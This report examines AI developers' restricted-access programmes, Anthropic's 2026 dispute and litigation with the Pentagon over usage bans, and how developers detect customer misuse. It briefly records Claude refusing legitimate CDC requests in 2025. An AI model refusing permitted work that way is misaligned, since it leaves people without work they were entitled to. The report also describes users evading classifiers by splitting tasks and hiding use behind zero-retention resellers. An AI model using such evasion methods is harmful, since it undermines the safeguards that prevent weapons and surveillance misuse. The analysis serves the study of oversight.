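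OpenAI also has a restricted life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind. In June 2026 the company announced wider access to the model for selected US government and allied partners working on public health and defence against biological threats.

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counted five cases and stressed that no law had required Anthropic to act. The cases show that being a real scientist is weak evidence of a harmless purpose, but they do not establish that verified customers abused their looser safeguards.

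State weapons programmes are the hardest case, because a government laboratory could have well-qualified staff, a plausible public health mission and excellent information security, and would pass most of these checks. In its cyber programme, Anthropic addresses this partly by considering whether a state could compel access. If the same factor were applied to biology, it would also count against honest researchers in any country whose government has that power.

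### Different rules for governments

A security firm in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program must follow the same usage policy as everyone else. But a government body can sometimes negotiate changes to the policy, under a clause that lets Anthropic adapt its restrictions for government customers.

Anthropic's published example of a use open only to some customers is foreign intelligence analysis. An analyst might, for instance, use a foreign officer's phone records to work out where a military unit is moving. A private intelligence company could not use Anthropic's models for this, because Anthropic bans tracking people without their consent. Anthropic may allow it for "carefully selected government entities" if it is lawful. Anthropic considers how suitable its models are for the task, the agency's legal authority, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, how much independent and democratic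 oversight the agency is under, and the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic.

As of December 2025, this exception did not lift Anthropic's bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design and use, censorship, domestic surveillance or malicious cyber operations. It applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2 of Anthropic's safety framework, which excluded the company's most capable models because it had released them under the stricter Level 3.

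The clause in Anthropic's current usage policy includes neither limit. On its own, it would let the company relax any restriction, including the ban on weapons work, as long as it considered the remaining safeguards adequate. In practice, Anthropic has treated some restrictions as fixed, and its refusal to give them up led to its dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

Meta made an exception for a larger group of government users. Its policy for Llama bans military, warfare and espionage uses, but in November 2024 Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies could use Llama anyway, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older Llama model for possible military use. Meta said that use was unauthorised.

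Meta made similar exceptions for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it extended access to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the EU. South Korea's defence ministry was thus allowed to do the same work that the policy had forbidden a year earlier.

Since anyone can download Llama, the exception mainly gave these customers legal permission rather than technical access. Meta granted it through announcements and left the military ban in its published policy for Llama 4, so a contractor that read only the policy would conclude that military work was forbidden. It is unclear from Meta's licence terms whether the exception still applies, so the contractor would have to ask Meta about that and about which models it covers.

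### Objections to selective access

Independent researchers can complain that their legal status limits them more than their skill or honesty does. Anthropic gives individuals only Defense Access, so an expert who leaves a testing firm to work alone loses the tier for writing exploits. Setting up a one-person company may not help, because a company without an accreditation or public credit in its own name needs two certified testers.

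Approval for the lower tier can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a software security website, described a case in which Claude blocked a researcher's work in the morning and Anthropic approved the researcher that afternoon. This is one early case, and Anthropic says high demand has since slowed its reviews for the Red Team tier.

The argument for requiring customers to belong to an institution is stronger in biology. A university can have a biosafety committee that inspects laboratories and stops unsafe experiments, while a person working alone usually has nothing comparable. The argument is less convincing for research done entirely on a computer, although someone could still produce a harmful design in a laboratory later.

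Another objection is that the strongest tools go to organisations that are already powerful. Project Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need advanced cyber tools.

Anthropic can reply that repairing widely used software protects small users too. A village clinic, for example, benefits when the maker of its operating system fixes a flaw. But such repairs do little for a town whose water pumps run on custom-built software that no Glasswing partner maintains.

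Anthropic has also started restricting what customers can get from a model instead of which customers can use it. Since August 2026, businesses on its Enterprise plans have been able to scan code with a Mythos model through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot instruct the model to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that risk is much lower when users can get only specific outputs. Some risk remains because a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker. Anthropic intends the product for code that the customer owns, but an attacker could copy the public code of an open-source program that thousands of companies run and submit it as their own.

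Customers are also treated unequally based on nationality. A Brazilian grid operator would have to go through a review involving the US government to get Specialized Access, and OpenAI and Meta have made their government arrangements mainly with American allies. One argument for this is that a private company has no intelligence service to investigate foreign applicants, and mistakenly granting top-tier access could help somebody shut down a power grid. That argument is much less persuasive for a defensive tool that finds and repairs flaws in a hospital's own code.

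Outsiders also have little information to judge these programmes by. Anthropic publishes a detailed list of the evidence it wants from cyber applicants, which is more than many companies do. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, in describing its programme, reports how many customers applied, were refused, lost access or misused it. Some secrecy makes sense, because a forger could exploit knowing exactly how staff detect false documents. Totals would not help a forger, and they would show whether small firms are often refused and whether approved customers cause much harm.

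An intelligence agency may have good reasons to hide what it asks Claude to analyse, but Anthropic could state which bans it has relaxed in government contracts, and for how many agencies, without naming the agencies.

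## Who decides the limits when the customer is a government?

When Anthropic sued the US government in 2026, some of its government terms became public. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. The dispute over these bans led President Trump to order every federal agency to stop using Claude.

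### The complaints of 2025

The first complaints came from the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in September 2025. Semafor reported that Anthropic had turned down contractors working for federal law enforcement because it would not make an exception to its policy for surveillance. A contractor building software for ICE had to follow that policy, so it could not use Claude to track a person's movements even if ICE had legal authority to track them.

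The agencies had ample access to Claude, which Anthropic was offering to the federal government for $1, as Gizmodo noted, but they objected to being refused a particular kind of task. The Pentagon made a similar complaint a few months later.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, it cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. The two bans were in Anthropic's terms throughout this period, and the department did not treat them as a security problem.

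In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two bans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. He argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be.

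On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem hard to justify together, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

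Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump posted his order to federal agencies, with a six-month phase-out period for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military suppliers not to "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that barred suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as writing a company website.

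Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "we are very close here". Two days earlier, Michael had written the memo that justified the designation.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's announcement. It published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI also said Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked the government to offer all AI companies the same terms.

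The contract begins by allowing the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", as long as the use fits the law, "operational requirements" and established procedures for safety and oversight. This clause names no forbidden uses and relies on the law to set the exceptions. The "operational requirements" condition adds little protection, because the department decides what its operations require.

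The limits that follow are narrower than OpenAI's red lines. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of them does, this sentence does not forbid the use. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the department wrote for itself. It requires testing, senior review and "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not ban weapons that select their own targets.

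OpenAI argued that the department cannot loosen these limits by changing the rules, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. The published extracts support this for Directive 3000.09, which they cite by date. Their general phrase about law, regulation and policy has no date, so it does not exclude later changes, though unpublished parts of the contract may.

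The original surveillance clause banned "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities", where "these authorities" are the laws and orders that already govern intelligence work. The clause left unclear whether monitoring under an internal procedure was "unconstrained" and whether information that anyone can buy was "private".

OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March that dealt with much of this. It prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including by buying personal data from commercial sources. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services under the agreement; they would need a new contract. But the amended ban covers only deliberate surveillance, so it may not apply to Americans whose data an analyst collects while looking for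 someone else.

OpenAI relied on technical controls and its own staff as well as the contract. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack (the filters and other controls around the model). OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearance also work with the department. OpenAI argued that these measures make its limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's, which depended on the contract.

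OpenAI's filters are an advantage if they can recognise a forbidden use. Cloud deployment is a weaker safeguard against autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggested. OpenAI said these weapons would need a model running on the device itself. This is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a drone with a working link could send images to a data centre and receive a target in return. OpenAI's staff and filters would have to catch that use.

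### One request, four answers

Suppose a military agency buys location records for 200,000 phones in Columbus, Ohio, from a data broker. The agency asks a model to work out where each owner lives, works and worships, and to flag anyone who might be a foreign agent.

The law is unsettled on whether the government needs a warrant to buy location data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think the ruling covered data it bought. If the agency is right, the government can avoid the warrant requirement by buying the same records instead of demanding them.

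| Terms | May the agency do this? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "All lawful purposes" with no other limit | Yes, if its lawyers are right | The contract forbids only what the law forbids |
| Anthropic's two bans | No | This is mass surveillance of Americans, whether or not it is legal |
| OpenAI's original clause | Unclear | The records were for sale, and the agency has a stated purpose |
| OpenAI's clause after 2 March | Probably not | It covers deliberate tracking with purchased data |

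The law can be stricter than a developer's own restrictions. If a government agency secretly read one journalist's emails without a warrant, it would probably break the law. A general requirement to obey the law would cover this case, but Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would not, because the agency targeted only one person.

If Congress banned such purchases, the first answer in the table would become no without anyone renegotiating a contract. If a court approved them, that answer would become a firm yes. Anthropic's answer would stay the same in either case unless Anthropic decided to change it.

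### OpenAI's later principles

In July 2026 OpenAI published principles for its national security and law enforcement work, which it said also applied to its existing work with the Pentagon. The principles are more detailed than the published contract. For example, OpenAI will not support using AI to infer sensitive traits about identifiable people and then disadvantage them, to punish people for lawfully exercising their rights, or to fabricate evidence.

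On weapons, the July principles are more permissive than the red line OpenAI announced in February, "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The principles rule out weapons that choose and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". People must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other conditions of use, but they need not approve each strike. An officer could therefore authorise a system to attack tanks in a particular valley for two hours, and the system might then choose which tanks to attack. OpenAI says the two documents are consistent. That is true only if "direct" in the February version meant acting without human parameters, and most readers would not have understood it that way.

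OpenAI allows targeting work in general but promises closer scrutiny when a system automates much of it. It also refuses to distinguish between defence and offence, since the same operation can be described as either.

OpenAI's position on who should decide contains some tension. It wants democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", to set the limits, yet it says it will refuse any government's requests for uses that conflict with its principles. To resolve this, OpenAI supports legislation on surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses. Until Congress passes such laws, OpenAI's staff will interpret the principles case by case. OpenAI compares the results to "case law", but it promises to share them only within the company.

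### Google, xAI and federal purchasing rules

Other developers accepted lawful-use terms. Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed to the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard for classified systems. In April, The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement covering use of its AI for any lawful government purpose. According to that report, the agreement states that the system is not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

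If the report is accurate, Google gave up more control than OpenAI, which kept its own filters. The statement about the system's intended use may have some force in a dispute, but it is weaker than a government promise not to use the system in unintended ways.

The government has also tried to make permission for any lawful use a standard contract term outside the military. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for many federal agencies, proposed a contract clause that would let agencies use AI systems for any lawful government purpose. Under the draft, a system also could not refuse tasks because of the supplier's discretionary policies. A developer therefore could not keep a restriction that went beyond the law, even for an agency that did not object to it.

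### Two laws and two court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company filed two cases on 9 March. It challenged one designation in a federal court in California, along with the orders Trump and Hegseth had posted online. It challenged the other designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because only that court could hear the case.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
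|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a system |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation set aside, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

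In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and in August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the label did not fit a supplier that had openly insisted on its contract terms. The law was aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code.

The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. Michael first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The government did not rebut this evidence, and then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many defence software suppliers could do that, and that the department and its contractors test each new version of Claude before using it.

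Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to stop military suppliers from doing any business with Anthropic. But Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and she accepted that it could choose another supplier.

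The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic to Anthropic. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

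In September the majority held that a supplier can be a supply chain risk without intending harm. The judges read "manipulate" to include skilfully controlling a product, and "deny" to include declining to allow something. They wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department could not keep using an old version forever.

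Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the words around "manipulate" concern subversion and deceit, and that Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

OpenAI's contract suggests that her worry is realistic. OpenAI has full discretion over filters that can block a request, and it trains new versions of its models. If the department decided that one of those filters obstructed lawful work, the majority's definition could cover OpenAI too. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objects more broadly in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for any technology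 company that sells to the military.

The two courts can both be right about the definitions because the laws use different words. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts disagree more directly about the government's motive. Lin concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that they excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

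Some evidence supports each view. In February, Hegseth had threatened to impose the designation unless Anthropic accepted the term, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. But Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. This supports Lin's view, because a company's press statements have little to do with whether its software is safe.

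On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November, and the two sides had not settled.

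Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September it expected to move all its classified AI work to other models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). But in April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and according to news reports, NASA and the NSA had started using it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department was apparently adopting one Anthropic model while trying to remove the others.

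### The case for leaving the limits to the law

The government's main argument is about democratic authority. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but the public has no vote on Anthropic's usage policy. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Amodei accepted part of this argument, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

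The government also makes a practical argument, that "mass surveillance" has no agreed threshold. Suppose an analyst wants to check the phone records of 5,000 airline passengers, many of them American, for links to a bomb plot. Somebody has to decide whether that counts as mass surveillance, and the plane may leave in an hour. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, but a commander might see it as having to ask a supplier for permission in the middle of an operation.

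Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. News reports in the court record linked this to Palantir, a defence software company, and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection. The department still saw the question as a warning sign that Anthropic might one day interfere.

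Different restrictions from each supplier would make this problem worse. A contractor that built one intelligence system from three companies' models would have to follow three policies, and the strictest would limit the whole system. A standard lawful-use clause avoids that. The D.C. Circuit accepted a related argument, that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining how every major contractor used Claude.

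The operational argument is weaker than it seems because "lawful" can also be vague. The analyst with the passenger list would still need a lawyer to say whether the search was legal. Under a lawful-use clause, the department's own lawyers would answer that question instead of Anthropic. They will usually answer faster, but they work for the organisation that wants to carry out the search.

The court records contain little evidence that Anthropic's limits had harmed an operation. In its briefs, the government relied repeatedly on a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The incident shows that safeguards can obstruct legitimate government work, but it involved neither of the two disputed bans.

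### The case for letting a developer refuse

Amodei argued that surveillance law lags behind the technology. Many privacy rules date from a time when a person had to read each file, so the cost of staff limited how many people a government could watch. A model can read the files of a whole city. The law may permit each step, from buying the data to combining and searching it, even though no legislature voted to allow the result. Purchased location data is one example of this gap, which Congress could take years to close.

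Anthropic's limit binds only its customers, and the government can buy another model. Hegseth could object that slow lawmaking does not entitle a company to make law, but a limit of this kind is not law. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to a different supplier. Hegseth told him that the department "had many other vendors to choose from", which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic held a veto.

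This defence holds only if there are other suppliers. If every leading developer had kept the same two bans, the military could not have obtained a comparable American model for those uses, and a few companies would in effect have set national policy. The military did have alternatives in 2026, since OpenAI, xAI and, reportedly, Google had agreed to lawful-use terms.

The reliability argument for the ban on autonomous weapons is different because it requires no claim to moral authority. A manufacturer that knows its crane can lift ten tonnes may refuse to sell it for lifting twenty, even if no law regulates cranes. A developer likewise knows things about its model's failures that a buyer may not. The department could answer that it tests weapons itself and should judge whether Claude is good enough. Testing might settle that disagreement, and this case for the ban weakens as models improve.

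Anthropic based its case partly on reliability, but it also told the court that removing the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". If a future Claude passed every test for autonomous weapons, Anthropic would have to decide whether the ban had been about reliability or values. A military customer planning years ahead would reasonably want to know that in advance.

On balance, Anthropic has the better case that a supplier may refuse to sell for two particular uses, and the government has the better case that it may then stop buying from that supplier. These positions are compatible, and Lin's ruling reflects both. The government has a much weaker case for the penalties that went beyond ending the contract, especially the ban on military suppliers doing any business with Anthropic, which the government's own lawyers did not defend.

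### A wide contract and two refused uses

The Pentagon could use Claude for almost any purpose, including planning, intelligence and even offensive hacking. Only two uses were prohibited, and the department may not have intended one of them, mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI said its talks with the department made clear that the department considered such surveillance illegal and was not planning it.

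If so, the two sides were fighting mainly over who had the right to forbid a particular use to a particular customer. Such disputes are hard to avoid through better drafting. Even if Anthropic had defined "mass" as 1,000 people, or listed the weapons it meant, an official who objected to any limit beyond the law would still have refused to sign.

The government's response also went beyond the two uses. Trump's order excluded Anthropic whatever the task, much as Anthropic excludes companies with Chinese owners. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage companies, announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude, though neither agency runs autonomous weapons.

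The effects also reached customers outside government. More than a hundred businesses told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the expected cost of the ownership rule.

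## How can a developer tell what a customer is doing?

Anthropic fought the Pentagon over two bans, but it would have had no way to check whether the department was following them. In April 2026 the company told the D.C. Circuit that it has no visibility into Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

Developers can observe most other customers more closely, though much of the evidence is indirect.

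### Where the evidence comes from

A developer can ask what the customer plans to do. OpenAI's approvals and the verified access programmes both depend on a declared use case, but customers can lie. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user in China who claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector while using Claude to draft a specification for a Chinese anti-torpedo system. A declaration is still useful because the developer can compare it with what the customer later does.

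Automated classifiers score each request or answer and can block it. They work quickly and at any scale, but a customer can evade them by dividing a forbidden project into tasks that look harmless. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but that its safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller pieces.

Aggregate analysis looks for patterns across many conversations. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. The personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions read like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed the deception. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian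 science, and some could also have served harmful purposes.

Staff can also investigate an account, using its login records, payments, links to other accounts and any conversations the developer has kept. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian freelance team that was building software for a swarm of attack drones. The team had used eight of the accounts only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic says that in its weapons development cases it banned every account it could link to the people involved, so it apparently banned those eight too. A use-based restriction then has the same effect as a customer-based one, because the team can no longer use Claude even to build a shop's website.

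A developer may also learn of a breach from someone outside the company. OpenAI told Anthropic about suspicious activity in Kenya, and Anthropic then found an account producing political posts in batches of 50, written to look like spontaneous public opinion. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, cases begin with intelligence partners and open sources as well as the company's own detection tools and enforcement team.

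### What hides a customer's use

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Others reach the model through an intermediary, and a few run it on a classified network. The table shows which parts of each method still work in these situations. The last column assumes that the developer has no access to the classified network.

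| Method | Data not retained | Access through an intermediary | Classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared use case | The declaration, with no conversations to compare it with | The intermediary's declaration, which may not cover its clients | Whatever the customer is allowed to disclose |
| Automated classifier | It can block a request at once, but staff cannot reread the text later | It can score the text, but not identify the sender | Nothing reaches the developer |
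| Aggregate analysis | Volumes and counts of flags | Many people's requests mixed together | Nothing reaches the developer |
| Account investigation | Login, payment and volume records | Records of the intermediary's account, unless it helps | The contract and the bills |
| Outside report | A lead that is hard to confirm | It may name a user the developer cannot identify | Often the only lead, and the proof may be secret |

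Intermediaries can obscure what a customer is doing even when the developer keeps all the data. Anthropic found an account that looked like one customer but belonged to an unauthorised reseller serving more than a dozen. One of these customers used Claude for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The reseller's other customers had nothing to do with that research, so Anthropic could learn little from the account's overall history about who was asking or why.

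Authorised intermediaries know more about their own clients than developers do, but in 2024 Klyman found little evidence that they enforced developers' policies. OpenAI's new approval rule for platforms is meant to improve enforcement by requiring the platforms to investigate suspected misuse.

A developer can sometimes monitor how its model is used on a classified network. OpenAI says that its cloud-only arrangement with the Pentagon, in which it runs its own classifiers, will let it "independently verify" that the department does not cross its red lines. OpenAI can learn more this way than Anthropic could. But a classifier cannot always identify whether a list of phone numbers belongs to Americans, and the analyst who knows may not say. The public would also have to rely on OpenAI's account, because staff with security clearance cannot publish what they see.

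### Why the customer's identity is evidence

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when breaches are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of other requests. The table shows the results for a million requests from ordinary customers, where 1 request in 10,000 is a breach, and a million from a riskier group, where 1 in 100 is.

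| | Ordinary customers | Riskier group |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 100 | 10,000 |
| Breaches flagged | 90 | 9,000 |
| Harmless requests | 999,900 | 990,000 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,999 | 9,900 |
| All flags | 10,089 | 18,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 47.6% |

The detector and the text it scans are the same in both columns, but a flag on an ordinary customer is almost certainly a mistake, while a flag on a customer in the riskier group is correct about half the time. So a developer that prohibits certain uses but will serve any customer still has good reason to ask who its customers are.

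Anthropic reasoned this way in May 2026, after a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could help it spread and evade immunity. Such work can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the research at a military institute. Although the classifier had already blocked the exchanges, Anthropic investigated further, partly because of that affiliation.

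The investigation uncovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve. The platform had hidden their conversations by using a service with zero data retention. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the scientists kept reaching Claude through partners that did not retain data.

Using identity as evidence still produces many false flags. In the riskier group, 99 requests in 100 are harmless, and more than half of the flags are wrong. A developer also rarely knows a group's true breach rate. It may estimate the rate from past investigations, but if its staff mostly investigate Chinese accounts, they will mostly find breaches by Chinese accounts. All six weapons cases in Anthropic's September report involved users in China, Russia or Yemen. That may reflect who misuses Claude for weapons work, or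 it may partly reflect where Anthropic looked.

Checking a flagged request a second time can help as much as knowing who the customer is. Suppose another detector with the same error rates checks the 10,089 flags on ordinary customers. It would keep 81 of the 90 real breaches and only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so about 45% of the remaining flags would be correct. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. If a poisons specialist's question about a toxin sets off the first detector, it will probably set off the second too. A person who reads the whole conversation might see that the specialist is treating a patient, but only if the developer has kept the conversation.

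### Acting on suspicion

A developer that waited for proof of a violation would seldom act. Until November 2026, Anthropic's policy provided for penalties "if we learn" that a customer had broken it, but it now provides for them "if we suspect that you may have" done so. Rijo, who compared the two versions, notes that Anthropic also expanded its list of responses to include warning customers and limiting their access. The company was already issuing warnings, so the lower threshold is the more important change.

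Anthropic does not say how strong a suspicion has to be. In the example above, one flag on an ordinary customer might justify a closer look but hardly a suspension, because more than 99% of such flags would be wrong. A business that has built its product on Claude could reasonably want to know in advance whether it can lose service over a single flag.

Anthropic's published totals don't show how often it bans accounts wrongly. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, when the older wording applied. Users filed about 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of those appealed. Nearly all the bans may have been right, but reviewers may also have relied on the same evidence as the original decision, and innocent users may have opened accounts with a competitor instead of appealing. The total also includes bans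 for breaching the terms of service and the rules on supported regions, so it doesn't show how many customers lost access because of a forbidden use.

### When the use is ambiguous

A customer rule can give a developer simpler grounds for a ban than a use rule. In two of Anthropic's biology cases, researchers in countries it does not serve used Claude to redesign toxins. They described mostly medical aims, and some of the compounds could have become either painkillers or paralysing agents. Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop novices from making known biological weapons, so they let most of this work through. Anthropic banned both researchers for breaking its rules on supported regions, so it did not have to decide what the toxins were for.

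That solution would not have been available if the same researchers had worked in a supported country. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called these judgements "an incredibly nuanced situation", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic concluded that classifiers cannot allow the beneficial work while blocking the harmful work. It now argues that providing advanced help with biology requires evidence about the account and the institution, along with some data retention.

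Back-office tasks can be just as hard to judge. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to compare suppliers' prices, merge spreadsheets and write requests for quotes. Almost any company does the same, and Anthropic acknowledged that each request looked mundane. The manager was trying to get goods with military uses into Russia despite European trade controls. Briefings to the bureau's director, which Claude also helped to write, stated this openly, but a more careful customer would have written them without Claude.

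Detection can also come too late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the system ran on the service's own computers with a different model, so the ban stopped further development but not the surveillance. In a related Iranian case, Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but helped with much of the software for doing so. Anthropic has expressly banned building such tools since November 2026, though its safeguards still have to detect them from the code.

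Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable or new, so they do not show what share of breaches it finds.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In May 2025, after complaints from staff and the public, Microsoft looked into whether the Israeli military was using its cloud and AI services to harm people in Gaza. Its reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft (2025) said the reviewers had found no evidence of such use, or of any breach of its terms. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

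On 6 August the Guardian reported that a military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft's terms prohibit this use. The company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and on 25 September it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith, the company's president, told staff that investigators had used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements and internal messages, and had never opened the customer's files. The records supported parts of the Guardian's account, such as the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Such records can show how much a customer stores, but not whether the files contain intercepted calls. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not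 access because of its privacy commitments.

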